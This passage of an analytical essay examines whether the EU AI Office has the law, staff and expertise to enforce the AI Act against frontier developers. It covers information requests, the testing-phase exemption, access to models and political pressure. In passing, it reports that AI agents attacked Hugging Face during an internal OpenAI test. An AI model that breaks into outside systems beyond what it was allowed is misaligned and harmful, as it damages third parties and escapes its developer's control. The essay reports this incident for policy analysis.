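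The Commission did not name any recipients of its information requests until October. On 9 October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that the Commission was demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by their models. The Scientific Panel, whose members helped write requests to the two companies, held its special meeting the same day, 68 days after the office's powers began.

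By the standard in the table, 68 days is slow, because a company may overwrite its logs in that time. But outsiders don't know what the office asked for in August or what OpenAI handed over voluntarily. The staff may have turned to the panel because they couldn't write the technical questions themselves, or simply because the law provides its experts for this purpose.

Brando Benifei's complaint that "we" learned of the break-in from a blog has the same problem. He sits in the European Parliament, so he would not necessarily know whether OpenAI had told the AI Office in confidence. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know their model was involved. If OpenAI missed that deadline, OpenAI was at fault, and the office could be criticised only for what it did next.

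### Does the Act cover tests before release?

The agents attacked Hugging Face during a test inside OpenAI, which raises a legal question that technical skill cannot answer, namely whether the EU's rules cover testing. Benifei and three other members of the Parliament argue that the rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Regnier rejected this, saying the Commission can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

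Both sides can cite the AI Act. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development of a model before its developer places it on the market. But Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. The Commission can argue that this duty would mean little if it began only at release.

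The argument is strongest for a model that is already on sale. One of the two models OpenAI used in the test was its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol was on the European market at the time, the exclusion for work before release would not cover it. The members of Parliament have the better case for a model that OpenAI never released in Europe. Deciding whether the tested version and the version on sale count as the same model would take technical evidence, but only the EU's courts can settle what Article 2 means.

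OpenAI could also argue that it can't be fined for what it did before August 2026. Its duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine it began a year later, after the July break-in. Officials who concentrated on the company's current safeguards instead of punishing the break-in might therefore be acting on sound legal grounds rather than out of timidity.

### Can the office test a model?

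Before its enforcement powers began in August, the AI Office relied on companies to offer access to their models. In May OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not led to access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Regnier would not say whether the Commission had asked for Mythos, and said it had not decided whether the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency or another team would use OpenAI's offer. He promised that once the enforcement powers began, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed", access to Mythos, IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports.

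The EU eventually tested Mythos, but it took months because of American export controls, according to The New Indian Express. An EU official admitted that such a delay could happen again. The article doesn't say who ran the test, what they found or whether they used the EU's legal power to demand access. The test shows that the EU can get access to a frontier model, but not that its staff can draw out the model's full abilities.

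etailment reports that in September the Commission was still building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models. The Commission had known since 2024 when its powers would start, so it seems to have prepared late. A shortage of engineers could explain the delay, but so could the budget, or the security requirements for holding a model that a foreign government would like to steal.

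The European Commission now has an unusually strong procedure for demanding access to AI models. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can ask for a model's weights, source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't watch the test. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law, even before opening formal proceedings.

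But the staff have to write the demand, and it must specify the technical means and conditions of access. It may also set a minimum speed. This is easy to get wrong. AISI found that some cyber tasks took up to 50 million tokens. At 100 tokens a second, one attempt would take

50,000,000 / 100 = 500,000 seconds ≈ 5.8 days

Running a hundred such attempts one after another would take more than a year and a half. To finish them in six weeks, the office would need to run about 14 at once. An official who accepted a connection too slow for that would have to cut the test short.

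The regulation also raises the standard for evidence. Before the Commission can fine a developer, it must send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer may submit 50 pages of argument plus annexes, and the outside technical experts it hires can read nearly all the documents in the Commission's file without redactions. If the office's testers used the wrong settings, those experts will probably notice long before a judge does.

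AFP's report in The New Indian Express on 6 October listed only requests for information as enforcement so far. The office could hold a structured dialogue or evaluate a model without announcing it, so it may have done more than the report lists. A fine by December would have been surprisingly fast. Christoph notes that the Commission's early proceedings under the Digital Services Act produced no fines in the first year, and the team on those cases was larger and had more enforcement experience.

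### The critics and the Commission's answer

Most critics have complained about the size of the AI Office. The Next Web reports that Axel Voss was one of the five members of the Parliament who signed the letter in May about the office's resources. Voss, who belongs to the same German party as Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, had earlier proposed over 200 staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes continuing criticism in October of the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it.

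Others want the office to have more technical expertise as well as more staff. Benifei told AFP that it needs political backing, independence, resources and technical staff. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, said it needs "far more people and technical expertise". Neither gave an example of a technical mistake by the office.

Satariano and Kang's New York Times article *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind* draws on more than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts. The version carried by The Indian Express lists limited technical knowledge among the reasons governments have fallen behind, along with national politics, international divisions and fear of losing an economic race. It adds that the EU has taken years to carry out its law, which some people think already needs updating. This is a plausible account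 of why regulation is slow, but the article covers governments in general and does not assess the AI Office's staff.

The article is more informative about politics. Von der Leyen met senior officials on 4 September to prepare a speech largely about AI. Afterwards, according to a person briefed on the meeting, she and her commissioners were still asking whether to regulate more strictly or whether that would cost Europe too much if other countries did not follow. Their hesitation could delay a case that the AI Office's specialists had prepared well.

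Pressure from Washington gives the Commission a reason to hesitate. Soares reports that when the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google 890 million euros under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". But the Commission went ahead with that fine, so caution does not always stop it from acting against a large American company.

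The Commission answers that the law is working. Regnier called the rules "fully fit for purpose" and said they had already forced developers to give regulators information, though he would not say what kind. Virkkunen defended the Act's ability to keep up with the technology and pointed to the advice of the Scientific Panel, Arab48 reports. Both claims are hard to check because the developers' replies are confidential.

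Virkkunen also said in October that the present risks are mainly in cybersecurity and that biological weapons are a more serious worry for the future. The summer's incidents support her view, but a unit whose technical staff come mostly from cybersecurity would also tend to reach it, because those are the risks they find easiest to see. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Soares that cyber risks were a possible place to start, but warned against ignoring biological risks or loss of control just because there had been no visible warning.

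### Expertise, headcount, law or caution

The office was weak before August 2026 more because of the law than because of its staff. It could not compel anyone to answer, and it is still unclear whether it may punish a developer for what happens in internal tests. American export controls, which no official in Brussels could lift, delayed the test of Mythos.

Headcount limits how much the office can do at once. A Commission official told Soares that the safety unit had 38 people in July. The present staff can read more than 30 replies, but they probably could not investigate OpenAI and Anthropic while testing new models from several other companies.

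Political caution might explain the mild language in August and the decision to rely on dialogue with some developers. The evidence is circumstantial, and officials who expected to get better information by staying friendly would have behaved the same way.

The strongest hint that the AI Office lacked expertise is that AISI tested Mythos in the spring without any legal power to demand it, while the EU had to wait. Law alone therefore can't explain the wait. Anthropic may have trusted AISI's testers and secure computers more than the Commission's, or it may have found it easier to work with a government that couldn't fine it. The unfinished test environments could also reflect a lack of expertise, but they have other possible causes. No public evidence shows the AI Office accepting a bad test or missing something that a specialist would have seen.

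Outsiders would have almost no way to see such mistakes, however. They haven't seen the questions, the replies or the results from Mythos, and no court has reviewed a decision. They also don't know how many of the technology specialists recruited in 2024 are still there.

The Commission could fix some of this without revealing confidential information. It could publish the questions it sent in identical form to many companies. A member of the Parliament could ask how many technical staff leave each year. Piotr Müller's question produced the first official description of the safety unit's background. An independent examiner could also test the staff with a mix of sound model reports and reports with planted faults, such as a token budget far too small for the task, and publish how many faults the staff found and how many sound reports they wrongly rejected.
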